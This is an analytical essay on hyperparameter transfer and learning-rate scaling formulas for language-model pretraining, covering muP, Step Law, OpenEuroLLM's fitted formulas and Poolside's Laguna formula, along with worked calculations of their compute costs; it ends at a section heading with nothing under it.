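GPT-3's list and DeepSeek's formulas both give larger models lower learning rates. Maximal update parametrization, or muP, is a transfer method that keeps the best learning rate about the same as a model gets wider. A model's width is the number of values it uses to represent each token between layers.

In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI trained small image classifiers of different widths with and without muP. Without it, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192, and the narrowest model's best rate worked very badly in the widest one. Under muP, the best rate was stable across widths.

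### Why wider layers need smaller steps

Each value in a hidden layer is a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer. Before training, the weights are random, so positive and negative terms largely cancel and the sum over n inputs grows only as √n. Developers have long compensated by giving the weights an initial standard deviation proportional to 1/√n.

Training updates tend to reinforce one another rather than cancel in this way, because the optimizer shifts each weight in a direction that suits its input. Their combined effect therefore grows in proportion to n. Adam, the optimizer that AdamW modifies, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, however small the gradient.

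Suppose every input to a neuron has size 1 and every weight changes by 0.001, with the same sign as its input. At width 256, the neuron's weighted sum of inputs changes by 0.256. At width 4,096, it changes by 4.096, which is enough to disrupt training. Dividing the learning rate by 16 brings the change back to 0.256.

But lowering the learning rate for the whole model would make the embedding layer learn too slowly. Each token looks up its own list of values in that layer, without a sum over the width, so an update has the same effect in a narrow model as in a wide one. muP therefore uses different rules for different parts of the model. The table shows these rules for a developer that used Adam to find a best learning rate of 0.008 (an invented figure) at width 256 and wants to train a model of width 4,096.

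| Setting | Change with width n | Width 256 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, embeddings | none | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Learning rate, hidden matrices | 1/n | 0.008 | 0.0005 |
| Learning rate, output layer | none | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Initial standard deviation, hidden matrices | 1/√n | 0.0625 | 0.0156 |
| Initial standard deviation, output layer | none | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Multiplier on the output layer's result | 1/n | 1 | 1/16 |

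The output layer also sums over the width, but muP keeps its learning rate unchanged and divides its result by 16, which shrinks the effect of each update by the same factor. The "best learning rate" that stays the same is 0.008, from which the developer calculates all the others.

muP also changes attention. A transformer compares two tokens by multiplying two lists of d numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. Developers usually divide the sum by √d, but muP divides it by d because training makes the two lists correlated, so the products stop canceling. This matters only if d grows with the model. The GPT-3 family mostly kept d fixed and ran more of these comparisons in parallel.

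With these rules, one training step changes each layer's output by about the same amount at any width. As the width grows, training approaches a limit, and the curve of loss against learning rate settles into a fixed shape, with its lowest point at a fixed learning rate. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2026) proves this for a simplified network that only multiplies matrices and learns by plain gradient descent, but not for transformers. The simplified network's best learning rate converges to a positive constant under muP and falls toward zero under the standard setup.

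A small model is useful for tuning only if it is wide enough that its best learning rate has stopped changing with width, while its loss is still changing. If the loss had stopped changing too, there would be no reason to train the large model. Yang and colleagues found in experiments that such a width exists, but they could not explain why.

### The GPT-3 test

To test muP at scale, the team trained a new version of OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. To tune the settings, it cut the width to 256, which left about 40 million parameters. It trained this small model 467 times with random settings, 350 times on 4 billion tokens and 117 times on 16 billion. About a fifth of the runs diverged.

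The search covered six settings, but only the learning rate and the scale of the initial weights made much difference. The team copied the best values to the large model and trained it on 300 billion tokens. The relative cost of the search was:

40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion) / (6.7 billion × 300 billion) = 6.5%

Yang and colleagues report this as 7%. They compared the result with a new run using GPT-3's original settings and with the scores OpenAI published in 2020. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the right ending for a passage, and in LAMBADA, it predicts a passage's last word.

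| | 6.7B with muP | 6.7B, original settings, new run | 6.7B, published | 13B, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 1.98 | 2.03 | | |
| HellaSwag, no examples given | 72.0% | 66.7% | 67.4% | 70.9% |
| LAMBADA, no examples given | 73.5% | 70.8% | 70.3% | 72.5% |
| LAMBADA, a few examples given | 74.7% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 81.3% |

On most tasks the muP model performed about as well as the 13-billion-parameter one. OpenAI had trained both sizes on 300 billion tokens, so this amounts to a compute-equivalent gain of nearly 2.

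Not all of that gain came from muP. The new baseline run mistakenly used an older way of encoding word positions. The muP model also trained at higher numerical precision, because it kept diverging at the lower one, and used a different schedule for lowering the learning rate. The team had found that schedule on the small model, so some of its benefit is due to muP. Beating GPT-3's settings also doesn't show that muP would beat a well-tuned model. The muP model's weight matrices had a higher learning rate than the original's, which fits the evidence that GPT-3's published rates were low.

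A smaller experiment in the same paper isolates muP's effect better. The team tuned a 40-million-parameter translation model in two ways that used equal compute: trying 5 settings on the model itself, and trying 64 on a version a quarter as wide. It repeated each search 25 times. The median translation score was 35.33 when settings were copied from the narrower model with muP, and 35.00 with direct tuning. The bottom quarter of searches scored at most 35.27 with muP and at most 33.62 with direct tuning, a larger gap than at the median. Copying the narrower model's settings without muP made training diverge.

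### Longer training still needs a lower rate

The muP rules cover changes in width. *Tensor Programs V* also reported that settings carried over to longer training, but later work contradicts this for the learning rate. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (Shulgin, von Rütte and colleagues, 2026) notes that muP typically requires the batch size, momentum and length of training to stay fixed. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) notes that muP does not directly cover larger amounts of data.

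*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) therefore combines muP with a second rule, that the best peak learning rate is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of training steps. In 5,000-step runs on mixture-of-experts models, the best rate was about 0.02 at widths of 128, 256 and 512. The longest run, at width 1,024, took 376,000 steps, 75 times as many. By the second rule, a rate of 0.02 would have been about 4.2 times too high (the cube root of 75), so Apte lowered it to 0.0048.

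The exponent is uncertain. Shulgin and colleagues derive a square-root rule for a fixed batch size and cite experiments that support it. Their rule would give a learning rate of 0.0023 for the same run. The derivation leaves out weight decay and changes in the learning rate during training, so it may not describe real runs exactly. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose fit is described below, found an exponent of 0.35 for training tokens, which is close to a cube root.

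If the cube-root rule holds, the learning rate in the GPT-3 test was too high. Going from 16 billion tokens to 300 billion should have lowered it by a factor of 2.7. The team checked whether the best settings changed between 4 billion and 16 billion tokens, but the rule predicts only a 1.6-fold drop in the learning rate, which would be hard to see in a random search over a thousandfold range.

### Deeper models and newer optimizers

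Depth requires a separate correction. Every layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so each training step changes the total more in a model with more layers. A method called CompleteP multiplies each layer's output by 1/L, where L is the number of layers, and adjusts the learning rates to match.

*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended this correction to other optimizers and tested it on transformers with 3 to 192 layers. Without the correction, copying the shallow model's learning rate to deeper models gave consistently higher losses, although the best rate shifted less with depth than with width. A developer that skips the correction therefore loses efficiency but may still get a usable model. The GPT-3 test avoided the problem because the small model had the same 32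 layers as the large one.

The table above also applies only to Adam and closely related optimizers. Muon, Shampoo and SOAP are newer optimizers that treat each weight matrix as a whole instead of adjusting its entries separately, and each needs its own rules. Under Muon, for example, the learning rate for a square hidden matrix should not change with width.

Qiu and colleagues found that the best learning rate still rose with width for some of these optimizers, even with the right rules. muP's theory assumes that the model's width is far greater than the number of tokens it has trained on. Under that assumption, each update acts in only a few independent directions relative to the width. Real batches contain hundreds of thousands or millions of tokens, while widths are in the thousands, and the newer optimizers spread their updates over many directions. Some of them also fix the average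 size of an update's entries, so the step in each direction becomes too small as the model widens.

Two fixes that worked were splitting each matrix into blocks of a fixed size and rescaling every update according to how much it can stretch an input.

These details affect how good an optimizer looks. Qiu and colleagues used muP with a weight decay that falls as 1/width, and found that AdamW needed about 1.4 times as much compute as Muon, Shampoo or SOAP at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they scaled Muon by the rule that suits AdamW, its advantage at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1 times. Wen and colleagues had found an advantage of about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, and Qiu and colleagues suspect that poorly scaled settings explain such results. This remains a hypothesis because the two studies also differed in batch size and other ways.

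Qiu and colleagues advise more care when the width changes by more than a factor of ten, because larger studies with Adam found that muP can set the learning rate considerably too high. They suggest fitting a correction on top of muP. The worked example is in this range because its width changes by a factor of sixteen.

New architectures also require new derivations. Mixture-of-experts models needed a rule for the router, which assigns tokens to experts. In *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale*, Liu and Gu (2026) derived the rules for an architecture that keeps a running memory of the text. Unlike the standard setup, their rules kept the best learning rate stable across widths.

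But a stable learning rate doesn't guarantee a good model. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) tested muP on models of user activity with about 10 million to 500 million parameters. The best learning rate varied only twofold across sizes under muP, compared with fivefold under the default setup, yet the default setup reached a much lower loss at every size.

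### muP against a fitted formula

*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison between muP and fitting. The team, led by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, trained mixture-of-experts models with 550 million to 3 billion total parameters on about 120 billion tokens each, and fitted a formula in which the best learning rate falls with model size as N^(−0.22) and with training tokens as D^(−0.35). For muP, the team tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on about 200 billion tokens and applied published corrections for depth, weight decay and training length.

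The team then trained models of 4 billion and 12 billion total parameters on 500 billion tokens with each method, and the models using the fitted formula did better at both sizes. The team trained the 4-billion-parameter models on another 100 billion tokens of better data while lowering the learning rate. After that, the model with the fitted rate scored 43.51% on MMLU and 42.81% on CMMLU, a similar exam in Chinese, while the muP model scored 42.23% and 40.58%.

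Zhou and colleagues think newer architectures have already fixed the problem muP was meant to solve. Their models use QK-Norm, which rescales the lists of numbers that attention compares. The values inside their ordinary models did not blow up as width grew unless the researchers removed QK-Norm from the attention calculation. Tuning separate learning rates for four parts of the model also did not significantly improve on using a single rate.

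This is good evidence that muP is unnecessary for mixture-of-experts models, a popular kind, but it covers no other kind of model and only one type of learning-rate schedule. It is also weak evidence about muP's main advantage, tuning with little compute, because the small model was half the size of the 4-billion-parameter target. In the GPT-3 test, the small model was 1/168 the size of its target.

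Fitting the formula also took a lot of compute. If the team tried all seven of its listed learning rates at each of the four sizes, and compute rises in proportion to total parameters, the search used about nine-tenths as much compute as one 12-billion-parameter run. A developer would need to reuse the formula on much larger models to justify the search.

Some researchers still fit the learning rate across model sizes rather than assume that a single rate will carry over. *Dobb* (2026), which introduces another optimizer, measured the best rate on four small models and extrapolated to 772 million and 1.56 billion parameters.

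### What a rival gets from a method

muP gives a rival only the ratio between a small model's learning rate and a large one's, so the rival still has to find the small model's rate itself, whereas a fitted formula gives a learning rate directly. Yang and colleagues define a parametrization as a rule for changing settings with width, which need not specify the settings at any particular width.

muP carries over well because a rival runs its own sweep instead of using another group's constants. The sweep accounts for the rival's data, tokenizer, software and batch size. Differences in these details made GPT-3's learning rate up to 13 times too low for other groups' small models, and they are why Ant refitted DeepSeek's constants.

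The sweep can also be very small. Eight runs of the 40-million-parameter model on 4 billion tokens would take 7.7 × 10^18 FLOP, or 0.06% of the compute for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. Even the full search of 467 runs would have taken 0.1% of the compute DeepSeek used for its 67-billion-parameter model.

For a well-funded rival, muP still saves only a modest amount of compute, because the alternative also takes little. In the first section's invented example, sweeps at three scales took 0.9% of the main run's compute, so muP could save at most that much. A careful developer would use up part of that saving on additional runs to check the corrections for training length and very wide models. The rival also needs engineers who can implement the rules correctly. Microsoft released code for implementing them, along with a test that compares the size of each layer's output across widths and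 exposes mistakes within a few training steps.

A small group has more to gain. With muP and a correction for run length, EleutherAI could have set the learning rate for GPT-NeoX-20B from a sweep on a small model that took under an hour, instead of copying GPT-3's. But *Tensor Programs V* appeared in March 2022, a month after EleutherAI released the model.

Hou, Graham and Yurtsever (2026) object in *Weight Scale Rebalancing* that muP leaves tuning "relocated rather than removed", since every new architecture needs another small-model sweep. Their alternative repeatedly rescales pairs of weight matrices and calculates the matrices' learning rates from their dimensions and one constant. They chose the constant on small image classifiers and reused it for language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, which were competitive with ordinary models they had tuned individually. If this holds at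 larger scales, a rival could copy the constant along with the method and skip the sweep.

Forecasters learn almost nothing from muP. Its rules contain no losses, budgets or exponents that describe progress, so a developer can publish them without revealing how good its models are. The GPT-3 test did include a loss of 1.98, but OpenAI measured it on its own validation data with its own tokenizer, so outsiders can't compare it with other developers' loss curves. The test's roughly twofold gain was measured at only one scale and has the confounders described above.

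muP can improve a developer's own forecasts, though, by keeping its pilot runs close to their best settings. Outsiders benefit only if the developer also publishes the losses.

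## Step Law and OpenEuroLLM, two formulas that disagree

A developer that uses muP still has to find a good learning rate for a small model. In 2025 the Chinese company StepFun published formulas meant to remove even that step. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, call them Step Law and describe them as universal and "plug-and-play":

- learning rate = 1.79 · N^(−0.713) · D^0.307
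- batch size in tokens = 0.58 · D^0.571

N is the number of parameters, excluding the embedding table. Increasing N tenfold cuts the learning rate by a factor of five. With ten times as much text, the learning rate doubles and the batch becomes 3.7 times as large.

StepFun trained about 3,700 models on a total of roughly 100 trillion tokens. This took nearly a million GPU-hours, more than twice what Hugging Face used for the whole SmolLM3 project. The search covered eight learning rates, from 0.0007 to 0.0078, and eight batch sizes, from 33,000 to 4.2 million tokens. The dense models had 60 million to 1 billion parameters.

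For its main test, StepFun held back the largest case, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and trained it with 120 combinations of settings. Step Law's settings gave a loss within 0.094% of the lowest. The last column below uses Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla formula to estimate how much more training text the model would need to make up the difference.

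| Formula | Loss above the best | Extra text needed |
|---|---|---|
| Step Law | 0.094% | 3% |
| Porian and colleagues | 0.371% | 13% |
| DeepSeek LLM | 0.926% | 38% |

StepFun used its own data, tokenizer and learning-rate schedule throughout, which gave its formula an advantage over the other two.

The claim that Step Law is universal rests on further tests within the same setup. The best settings barely changed when StepFun altered the shape of a 430-million-parameter model. The settings Step Law predicts came within 0.5% of the best loss for mixture-of-experts models, and within 0.25% on three other data mixes, one of them 57% code. But the best learning rate changed when StepFun tried a second learning-rate schedule, and StepFun did not vary the optimizer, the weight decay or the tokenizer.

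The batch-size formula also depends heavily on the longest runs. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, refitted it to StepFun's published results. With all the dense runs, the exponent was 0.584, close to StepFun's 0.571. Excluding the largest token budget for each model size lowered it to 0.468. The batch sizes predicted by Step Law and this second fit differ by a quarter at 100 billion tokens and by a factor of two at 10 trillion.

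### OpenEuroLLM fits its own

OpenEuroLLM is a European project that builds open language models. Instead of using Step Law, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) ran a new search for the project, described in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*. They trained dense models of six sizes, from 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on up to 300 billion tokens of filtered web text.

Their grid had five learning rates, from 0.00025 to 0.004, and seven batch sizes, from 16 to 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens. They skipped unpromising combinations but tested at least 15 for each pairing of model size and token budget. They fitted a smooth curved surface to the losses and took its lowest point as the best setting.

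The smoothing was meant to reduce the effect of luck. Across training runs of a 50-million-parameter model with different random seeds, the best batch size on the grid switched between 32 and 64 sequences, and the loss at the best settings had a standard deviation of 0.0027. Step Law's 0.094% shortfall is a loss difference of about 0.002, so it could easily be noise.

The OpenEuroLLM formulas, with N now counting every parameter, are:

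- learning rate = 0.371396 · N^(−0.417) · D^0.0862
- batch size in sequences = 0.000099 · N^0.145 · D^0.460

The team fitted these formulas to the five smaller model sizes and tested them on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The average error relative to the best grid point was 37% for the learning rate and 22% for the batch size. Relative to the smoothed optimum, the errors were 28% and 10%. Neighboring grid values differ by a factor of two, so the formulas' average error was less than one grid step.

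Ajroldi and colleagues took parts of StepFun's approach, including the joint fit of learning rate and batch size, and replaced the constants, as Ant did with DeepSeek's formulas. They note that published exponents vary substantially between studies and conclude that reusing them in other setups has limited success.

### One model, three learning rates

Suppose a developer wants to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. The base-10 logarithms of N and D are 9.230 and 11.

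- Step Law: 0.253 − 0.713 × 9.230 + 0.307 × 11 = −2.95, which gives a learning rate of 0.0011.
- OpenEuroLLM: −0.430 − 0.417 × 9.230 + 0.0862 × 11 = −3.33, which gives 0.00047.
- Porian and colleagues, whose formula is 3.7 · N^(−0.36): 0.568 − 0.36 × 9.230 = −2.75, which gives 0.0018.

The highest rate is almost four times the lowest. Different ways of counting parameters explain very little of this gap. Leaving out the embedding table of OpenEuroLLM's 1.7-billion-parameter model would raise Step Law's rate by only 4%.

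Comparing batch sizes takes more care, because some papers count tokens and others count sequences, and sequence length varies between papers. The next table adds DeepSeek's formulas and the batch-size formula from Bergsma and colleagues, which is 0.0306 · D^0.383 in sequences of 2,048 tokens.

| Formula | Learning rate | Batch size in the paper's units | Batch size in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEuroLLM | 0.00047 | 248 sequences of 4,096 | 1.0 million |
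| Bergsma and colleagues | | 500 sequences of 2,048 | 1.0 million |
| Step Law | 0.0011 | 1.1 million tokens | 1.1 million |
| DeepSeek LLM | 0.00074 | 2.2 million tokens | 2.2 million |
| Porian and colleagues | 0.0018 | 1,140 sequences of 2,048 | 2.3 million |

In common units, three of the five batch sizes agree to within 10%. The two larger ones come from formulas that leave out the number of training tokens and use compute or model size instead. (The OpenEuroLLM paper mentions a batch of about 1.6 million tokens for this case, but its printed formula gives 1.0 million, and rounding is too small to explain the gap.)

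Much of the difference between the learning-rate exponents disappears when model size and data grow together, although the exponents look even further apart than the learning rates. If D is always 20 times N, Step Law's rate falls as N^(−0.41), OpenEuroLLM's as N^(−0.33) and Porian and colleagues' as N^(−0.36). The rate therefore changes in roughly the same way under each formula along that path, but its level differs. The formulas also differ in how they adjust the rate when a developer trains a small model on far more text. For 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, Step Law gives 0.0017 and OpenEuroLLM's formula gives 0.00038.

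### More text can raise the best learning rate or lower it

In both new formulas, the learning rate rises with the amount of training text, whereas most earlier work found that it falls. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained a 208-million-parameter model on 10 billion to 166 billion tokens and found that the best learning rate fell as D^(−0.32), where D is the number of tokens. It cites the same exponent from a study that used AdamW, a different architecture and other data. Zhou and colleagues found an exponent of −0.35.

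The difference comes from whether the batch size can change. Zhou and colleagues kept it at 4 million tokens, so more text meant a longer run, which needs a lower learning rate. StepFun and OpenEuroLLM chose the best batch size for each amount of text, and larger batches allow higher rates.

Ajroldi and colleagues fitted both versions to the same runs. With the batch size held fixed, their best learning rate falls as D^(−0.24), and at a given D it rises with batch size b as b^0.80. (These are the values near the middle of their range.) The best batch size itself grows as D^0.46. When the batch size grows at that rate, the exponent for the best learning rate is −0.24 + 0.80 × 0.46 = +0.13, close to the +0.086 they found by fitting the joint optimum directly. The same calculation for model size gives −0.41, compared with a direct fit of −0.417. The two signs are therefore consistent, because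 the best learning rate falls with D when the batch size is fixed and rises when the batch size is also optimized.

Shulgin and colleagues derived from optimization theory that the best learning rate should fall as training gets longer, even when the developer also tunes the batch size, as long as momentum stays fixed. In their theory, the best rate grows only with the square root of the batch size, too slowly to offset the longer run. But when they trained a 160-million-parameter model on 5 billion tokens, the best rate rose from 0.001 to 0.01 as the batch grew 16-fold. This implies an exponent of about 0.83, much closer to OpenEuroLLM's 0.80 than to the theory's 0.5, although they tested only a coarse grid of learning rates. They suggest that the best rate can rise when developers use extra text mainly to enlarge the batch rather than to add steps.

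This matters to anyone who copies a formula, because developers often choose the batch size to suit their machines. Suppose a developer keeps its batch size, trains on ten times as much text and adjusts the learning rate by Step Law. The developer would double the rate, whereas the fixed-batch studies suggest halving it, so the rate would be about four times too high.

### Schedule, weight decay and data

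The learning-rate schedule probably explains much of the gap between StepFun's and OpenEuroLLM's peak learning rates. StepFun lowered the rate along a cosine curve, so it averaged about half of its peak. OpenEuroLLM held the rate at its peak and lowered it only over the last fifth of the run, so it averaged about 90% of its peak. According to *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, runs whose steps add up to a similar total distance tend to reach similar losses. To match StepFun's average, OpenEuroLLM would need a peak 1.8 times lower than StepFun's, while the actual gap is a factor of 2.4.

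The best peak learning rate also depends on the final rate. StepFun trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 80 billion tokens with two schedules, one ending at a tenth of the peak rate and the other at a fixed 0.00001. The best peak was lower with the first schedule, because a high peak left the rate too high at the end. Many developers have ended at a tenth of the peak, so their published learning rates may be too low for someone who lowers the rate further. OpenEuroLLM also ended at 0.00001, and found that the learning rate that performed best after the final decay was up to four times the one that performed best before it.

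The schedule cannot explain why Porian and colleagues' formula gives the highest rate of the three, because they kept the learning rate constant, which should favor a lower value. But they also tuned a second optimizer setting, β2, and fitted their formula to models with at most 108 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The example model has 16 times as many parameters as the largest of these and 59 tokens per parameter.

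Weight decay, which makes the effect of old updates fade, complicates any comparison. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, the finished weights are roughly an average of the updates from the last 1/(ηλ) steps. Bergsma and colleagues express that span as a fraction of the whole run, B/(ηλD), where B is the batch size. They found that the best fraction is about 1 at one token per parameter and falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of tokens per parameter. For the 1.7-billion-parameter example, that gives 0.13.

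With a weight decay of 0.1, a common choice, the settings from the three formulas give these fractions:

| Formula | Steps in the run | Memory in steps | Fraction of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step Law | 90,000 | 8,900 | 0.10 |
| Porian and colleagues | 43,000 | 5,700 | 0.13 |
| OpenEuroLLM | 99,000 | 21,000 | 0.22 |

All three are within a factor of 1.7 of the recommended value, even though the learning rates differ by almost a factor of four. The developer could close the remaining gap by setting the weight decay to 0.08, 0.10 or 0.17. Bergsma and colleagues suggest adjusting the weight decay rather than the learning rate. Tuning the weight decay gave a lower loss than tuning the learning rate at six of the eight batch sizes they tested.

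This is a reason to think the formulas disagree less than they appear to, but it has limits. Bergsma and colleagues fitted their rule to models that used muP, and they found that training became unstable above a certain learning rate, whatever the fraction. Porian and colleagues set weight decay separately from the learning rate, so their λ does not mean quite the same thing.

The data and tokenizers also differ. StepFun trained on a mix of web text, books and code with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, while OpenEuroLLM used only filtered web text and a vocabulary of 50,304. StepFun's own tests suggest the mix of data matters little. Nobody has isolated the tokenizer's effect on these formulas.

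Finally, the best learning rate may not follow a straight line on a logarithmic plot. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* swept the learning rate for models of 22 million to 707 million parameters at a fixed batch size. The best rate fell more slowly at larger scales, so lines fitted to small runs gave rates that were too low. According to the paper, what matters is how far each step turns the weights relative to their size. At low learning rates, the weights take so long to settle at a stable size that a given rate turns them less than the small runs would suggest. Two groups that fit straight lines to different ranges can therefore get different exponents from the same curve.

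### An outside check at 4.7 billion parameters

In *Scaling Laws for Optimal LR and Batch Size*, Lingle trained models with 4.7 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens, in batches of 2.1 million. The best learning rate in the sweep was 0.00024 for both AdamW and Muon. The next table shows what the published formulas give for a model of that size.

| Source | Learning rate | Compared with the sweep |
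|---|---|---|
| Lingle's sweep | 0.00024 | |
| OpenEuroLLM | 0.00031 | 1.3 times |
| Step Law | 0.00054 | 2.2 times |
| DeepSeek LLM | 0.00065 | 2.7 times |
| Porian and colleagues | 0.0012 | 5.0 times |

OpenEuroLLM's formula comes closest to Lingle's best learning rate. Batch size does not explain why the formulas' rates are too high, because Lingle's batch was about twice as large as the one OpenEuroLLM's or StepFun's formula gives, and a larger batch should have raised the best rate. The best rate was also below the lowest value in StepFun's grid. This is only one setup, though, and it may happen to resemble OpenEuroLLM's.

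Lingle had also fitted a formula of this kind. It predicted the batch size well, but its learning rate was off by more than a factor of four. Lingle suspects that the error came from the weight decay, from a small constant in the optimizer, or from a detail of the normalization layers, and thinks the change of dataset is an unlikely cause.

### What the spread costs

Errors in batch size do less harm. Schaipp estimated that the largest batch size that wastes at most 5% of the compute is about four times the smallest. A range that wide would include all five batch sizes for the 1.7-billion-parameter example if it were centered on them. Like DeepSeek's band of near-optimal settings, this range makes a rough rule good enough.

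The learning rate needs more precision. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* measured the effect of a bad forecast on a 707-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. When the forecast was too low by a factor of about two (2.3 if the paper's logarithms are natural, 1.8 if they are base 2), the loss rose by only 0.0066, but making up for it took 17% more compute. A forecast with a quarter of that error, on the logarithmic scale, required 1.2% more compute.

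The extra compute needed therefore rises roughly with the square of the error in the learning rate. If that holds for larger errors, a developer that used the formula at one end of the almost fourfold spread when its best rate was at the other end would need at least 45% more compute. A developer that picked a value in the middle would need between 11% and 24% more at worst. Weight decay could offset part of this, and larger models may need less extra compute.

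A short sweep would take less compute than most of these errors would waste. The three learning rates for the 1.7-billion-parameter model are close to 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.002, which are neighboring values on OpenEuroLLM's grid. Lingle's result is a reason to add 0.00025. Testing all four on a 125-million-parameter model, with the same number of tokens per parameter and a batch size scaled by one of the formulas, would take about 2% of the main run's compute. The developer would still have to work out how the best rate changes with model size, but the formulas differ less on that than on the rate itself.

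Without a published formula, the developer might start with a grid like StepFun's. Training all 64 combinations at that small size would take 35% of the main run's compute. So by narrowing the search, the formulas can save a small developer up to a third of the main run's compute, though none is reliable enough to replace the search. For a company planning a run of 10^25 FLOP, the same 64 small models would take less than 0.01% of that run's compute.

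The published runs may be more useful than the formulas. StepFun and OpenEuroLLM both released the losses from their searches, and Schaipp used them to fit a new formula without training any models. This formula splits the effect of data into separate terms for batch size and number of steps, so even runs with a poor batch size can help fit it. Using just two batch sizes for each pairing of model size and token budget, or 28% of the runs, Schaipp got a batch-size exponent of 0.555, close to StepFun's 0.571. Fitting a rule directly to the best batch sizes in the same reduced data gave 0.210. The next developer can therefore fit a batch-size rule with far fewer runs, but still needs to find the best learning rate for each one.

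## Poolside's learning-rate formula in Yandex's hands

Developers rarely publish what they did with a rival's formula, but Yandex, a Russian technology company, did. In May 2026 Poolside, which builds AI models for programming, published a learning-rate formula it had just used on a large model. Six months later Yandex published that formula's prediction next to its own estimate for a model it was training.

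Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two mixture-of-experts models. Laguna M.1 has 226 billion parameters, with 23.4 billion active on each token, and Laguna XS.2 has 33 billion, with 3 billion active. Poolside trained both on more than 30 trillion tokens. M.1 came first and used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate throughout the run. For XS.2, Poolside switched to a schedule that holds the rate at its peak and lowers it only over the last 30% of the steps.

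One long run on the newer schedule can produce several finished models, because the developer can branch off at any point and lower the rate from there. But Poolside found that carelessly tuned runs of this kind sometimes did worse than well-tuned cosine runs with the same compute. It therefore fitted a formula for the peak, which the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* prints in full:

- learning rate = 10^4.488 · N^(−0.4639) · D^(−0.2661)

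N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. Multiplying N by ten divides the learning rate by 2.9, and multiplying D by ten divides it by 1.8. The formula holds for batches of 8.4 million tokens. For any other batch size, the developer divides that size by 8.4 million and multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the result.

For XS.2, the base-10 logarithms of N and D are 9.477 and 13.477. The exponent is 4.488 − 0.4639 × 9.477 − 0.2661 × 13.477 = −3.495, which gives a learning rate of 0.00032. XS.2 trained in batches of 24 million tokens, so the rate rises by a factor of 1.69, to 0.00054. Poolside reports about 0.00055 because it rounded the smaller batch to 8 million. It used 0.0005 to leave a safety margin.

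### The sweep behind the formula

Poolside trained models with 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion total parameters at six learning rates from 0.00008 to 0.006. It measured the loss at five token budgets between 30 billion and 480 billion. For each model size and budget, it fitted a parabola to the losses and took the learning rate at the lowest point as the best. It also extended the loss curves to 960 billion tokens, so some of the best rates on which the formula is based are forecasts.

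The formula fits the data reasonably well, but not closely. A version fitted to only the 16 best-determined points explains 89% of the variation in the logarithm of the best learning rate, and it is off by 14% on average at one model size. Its exponents differ somewhat from the other version's, but both give nearly the same rate for XS.2.

XS.2 used about 85 times as much compute as the largest run in the sweep, whereas DeepSeek extrapolated its 2024 formulas about 40,000-fold. Nearly all of XS.2's increase came from training on more text. It has only 1.4 times as many active parameters as the largest pilot model, but it trained on more than 60 times as many tokens.

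Poolside took the square-root correction for batch size from earlier theoretical work, not from the sweep, which used a single batch size. OpenEuroLLM's runs, which used a different optimizer, suggested an exponent of about 0.8 instead of 0.5, which would have raised the prediction for XS.2 by 37%.

Four sizes at six learning rates make 24 long runs. Poolside gives the active parameters of the smallest and largest models, 0.3 billion and 2.2 billion, and leaves out the two in between. That is enough to bound the cost as a share of XS.2's training compute:

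- Counting only the largest model's runs: 6 × 2.2 billion × 480 billion / (3 billion × 30 trillion) = 7%.
- Treating all four models as if they were as large as the largest: 4 × 7% = 28%.

If the middle two models had about 0.6 billion and 1.1 billion active parameters, the 24 runs took 13%, or 7 × 10^22 FLOP. EleutherAI used less than that to train GPT-NeoX-20B.

If each branch for a shorter budget lowered the learning rate over 30% of that budget, as XS.2 did, the branches added 135 billion tokens to every 480-billion-token run and raised the total to about 17%. This is close to Cottier's 16% for GPT-3-like models, though that figure also covered choices of architecture. Without branching, Poolside would have needed a separate run for each budget and about 50% more compute.

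The same 24 runs would take 1 to 4% of the compute needed to train a model like M.1, which has 23.4 billion active parameters. M.1 did not benefit, because Poolside fitted the formula after training it. But a developer that plans several models can spread the search's compute over all of them, and the search takes little compute compared with training the largest one.

The formula is therefore more useful to a rival that trains small models on a great deal of text. It could save such a rival perhaps a sixth of a training run, far more than the 0.9% in the first section's invented example. The saving is this large partly because Poolside searched so extensively. A developer willing to accept a rougher answer could stop at 120 billion tokens and use a quarter of the compute.

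The saving in time is smaller. Poolside released XS.2 five weeks after it started training the model on 2,048 GPUs. At the same speed, a sweep using 17% as much compute would have taken at most six days on those GPUs, or two days on the 6,144 GPUs Poolside used for M.1.

### A cheaper search with larger gains

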